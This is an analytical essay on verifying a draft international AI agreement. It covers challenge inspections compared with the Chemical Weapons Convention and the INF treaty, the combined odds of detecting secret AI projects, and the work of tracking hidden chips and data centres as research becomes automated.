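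Article X of the AI draft provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Any member may request one, and the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The country concerned then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from a member country may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The requesting and inspected countries must both approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

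Staff could not empty a large data centre under observation in 24 hours, but those at a small laboratory could wipe their disks in minutes. Inspectors also need good information before they choose sites, because they are limited to 20 inspections a year. Checking 200 suspected warehouses in one country would take ten years.

The consensus rule is a much bigger problem because the United States and China are at first the council's only members. The draft does not require an accused member to abstain, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The rule should work better against other countries, which have no vote, if neither power wants to protect them.

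If China vetoed an inspection, the United States could still use its own intelligence services. Article XII would also let it act alone on credible evidence, with measures ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes, after trying sanctions and other pressure if time allowed. A veto would therefore block the safest way to resolve a suspicion while leaving the dangerous ones available. Nor would a veto be good evidence of guilt, because, as Barnett notes, governments may refuse to open classified research programmes or military data centres whether or not they are hiding AI work there.

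Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accusing and accused states cannot vote. The host must let inspectors establish the relevant facts but may protect unrelated secrets. The detailed rules also let it delay inspectors' entry to the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

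The AI draft couldn't copy this voting rule, because excluding both sides from a two-member council would leave nobody to vote. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles may be a better model. It gave the United States and the Soviet Union each a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, 20 at first, that the other side could not veto. Those inspections covered only sites listed under the treaty. Inspections of any suspected building would be harder to accept, but a quota would at least limit how often a rival could use them to harass or spy.

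### A right that nobody has used

In almost 30 years, no country has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. There had been more than 5,500 routine inspections in over 80 countries by June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society. Routine inspectors check what a government has declared, usually with its cooperation, so they are much less likely to find a site it has left out.

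Arms-control specialists offer several explanations for members' reluctance to request challenge inspections. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the owner has moved the evidence, the accused can claim to be innocent. The accused may also retaliate with a request of its own. Private talks carry fewer of these risks, and the convention encourages members to try them first. During the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for a challenge inspection.

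*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, after the chemical attack in Douma, instead of launching airstrikes. An inspection might have settled doubts about one of the targets, which the article describes as a questionable choice.

The right may still have deterred some violations, since a cheat can't be sure it will go unused, though outsiders can't measure that effect. But experience with the chemical treaty suggests that governments hesitate to accuse each other even when the rules favour the accuser. Under the AI draft, they would face the same political risks and, if the accused power sat on the council, would also need its consent.

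### Adding up the chances

Several weak detection methods can be fairly strong in combination. In a hypothetical example, a secret project has a 20% chance each year of exposure by a whistleblower, a 15% chance through intelligence work and a 10% chance through interviews. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail in one year is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 61%, so the chance of detection is about 39%. Over three years, the chance of detection rises to about 77% (1 − 0.612³).

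The methods are unlikely to be independent, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. A project that forbids its staff to talk, pays for equipment in cash and avoids well-known researchers makes all three methods less effective. The methods can also help each other, as when an intelligence agency uses a hint from an interview to decide where to look.

The years aren't independent either. Suppose that half of all secret projects are careless, with a 70% chance of detection each year, and half are careful, with an 8% chance. The average for the first year is still 39%, but inspectors find only 60% of the projects within three years, because nearly all those still hidden by then are careful ones. If every project had a 39% chance of detection each year, about one in 1,600 would stay hidden for 15 years, whereas a careful project has a 29% chance of doing so. The second figure makes Biopreparat's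 long concealment much easier to explain.

The speed of detection also matters. A 39% chance of detection a year is equivalent to about 4% in any one month. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's upper limit, in about a month. Detection after three years would be useful against a slow research programme, but would probably come too late to stop a short run by a team that already had its method and chips.

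### When AI systems do the research

All these methods except satellites and other technical monitoring depend heavily on people, and AI companies are trying to reduce the number of people they need. In 2026 Scher wrote that people were still important to AI research, but that their role would probably shrink substantially within the next several years. He expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. He gives no figures for how much is automated now, so his forecast doesn't show that a secret project could already operate without human researchers. AI systems are also easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

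Further automation would weaken the methods in the invented example by different amounts. If a project needed only a tenth as many people, the yearly chance of exposure might fall to about 2% for whistleblowers and 1% for interviews. If intelligence work stayed at 15%, the combined chance of exposure within one year would fall from 39% to about 18%, and within three years from 77% to 44%. Holding intelligence work at 15% is optimistic, because much of it relies on human sources.

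Scher expects computing power to be the only essential input once AI systems can do the research. He regards data centres unknown to the inspectors as the hardest problem. Classifiers that monitor declared chips for banned research would not help, because a project could use hidden chips both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas.

Barnett points out that a model which needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive, and nobody can yet prove to another government that every copy of a model has been deleted. He therefore thinks it is far easier to prevent the training of a model that can automate research than to control the model afterwards.

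It is still unclear how much a small hidden cluster could achieve, because researchers disagree about how far a shortage of computing power would slow automated research. Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which ideas were useful, and would then be easier to detect.

Finding those chips would mean working out where years of production had gone. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch was looking only for large sites and used public information, so governments could do better. Even so, missing just 1% of the total would leave about 200,000 chips unaccounted for. If governments could track every new chip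 from the factory, they would need a thorough search only once, when the agreement began.

A state could hide a large computing site, but it would be difficult. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, which some aircraft-carrier reactors can produce, so a state could power it off the grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could even put a cluster of this size under the sea, although the frequent repairs during a large training run would be extremely difficult there. It concludes that using an ordinary industrial building would be much easier, because deliveries and staff attract no attention. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of companies that supply data-centre equipment and examining building designs for hidden rooms.

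Barnett recommends that governments start locating chips now. They could also steer small buyers towards renting computing power from large data centres, so that fewer chips end up in unrecorded locations. He expects no clear warning before it is too late to restrain AI development, since nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to tell when a model can drive research by itself.
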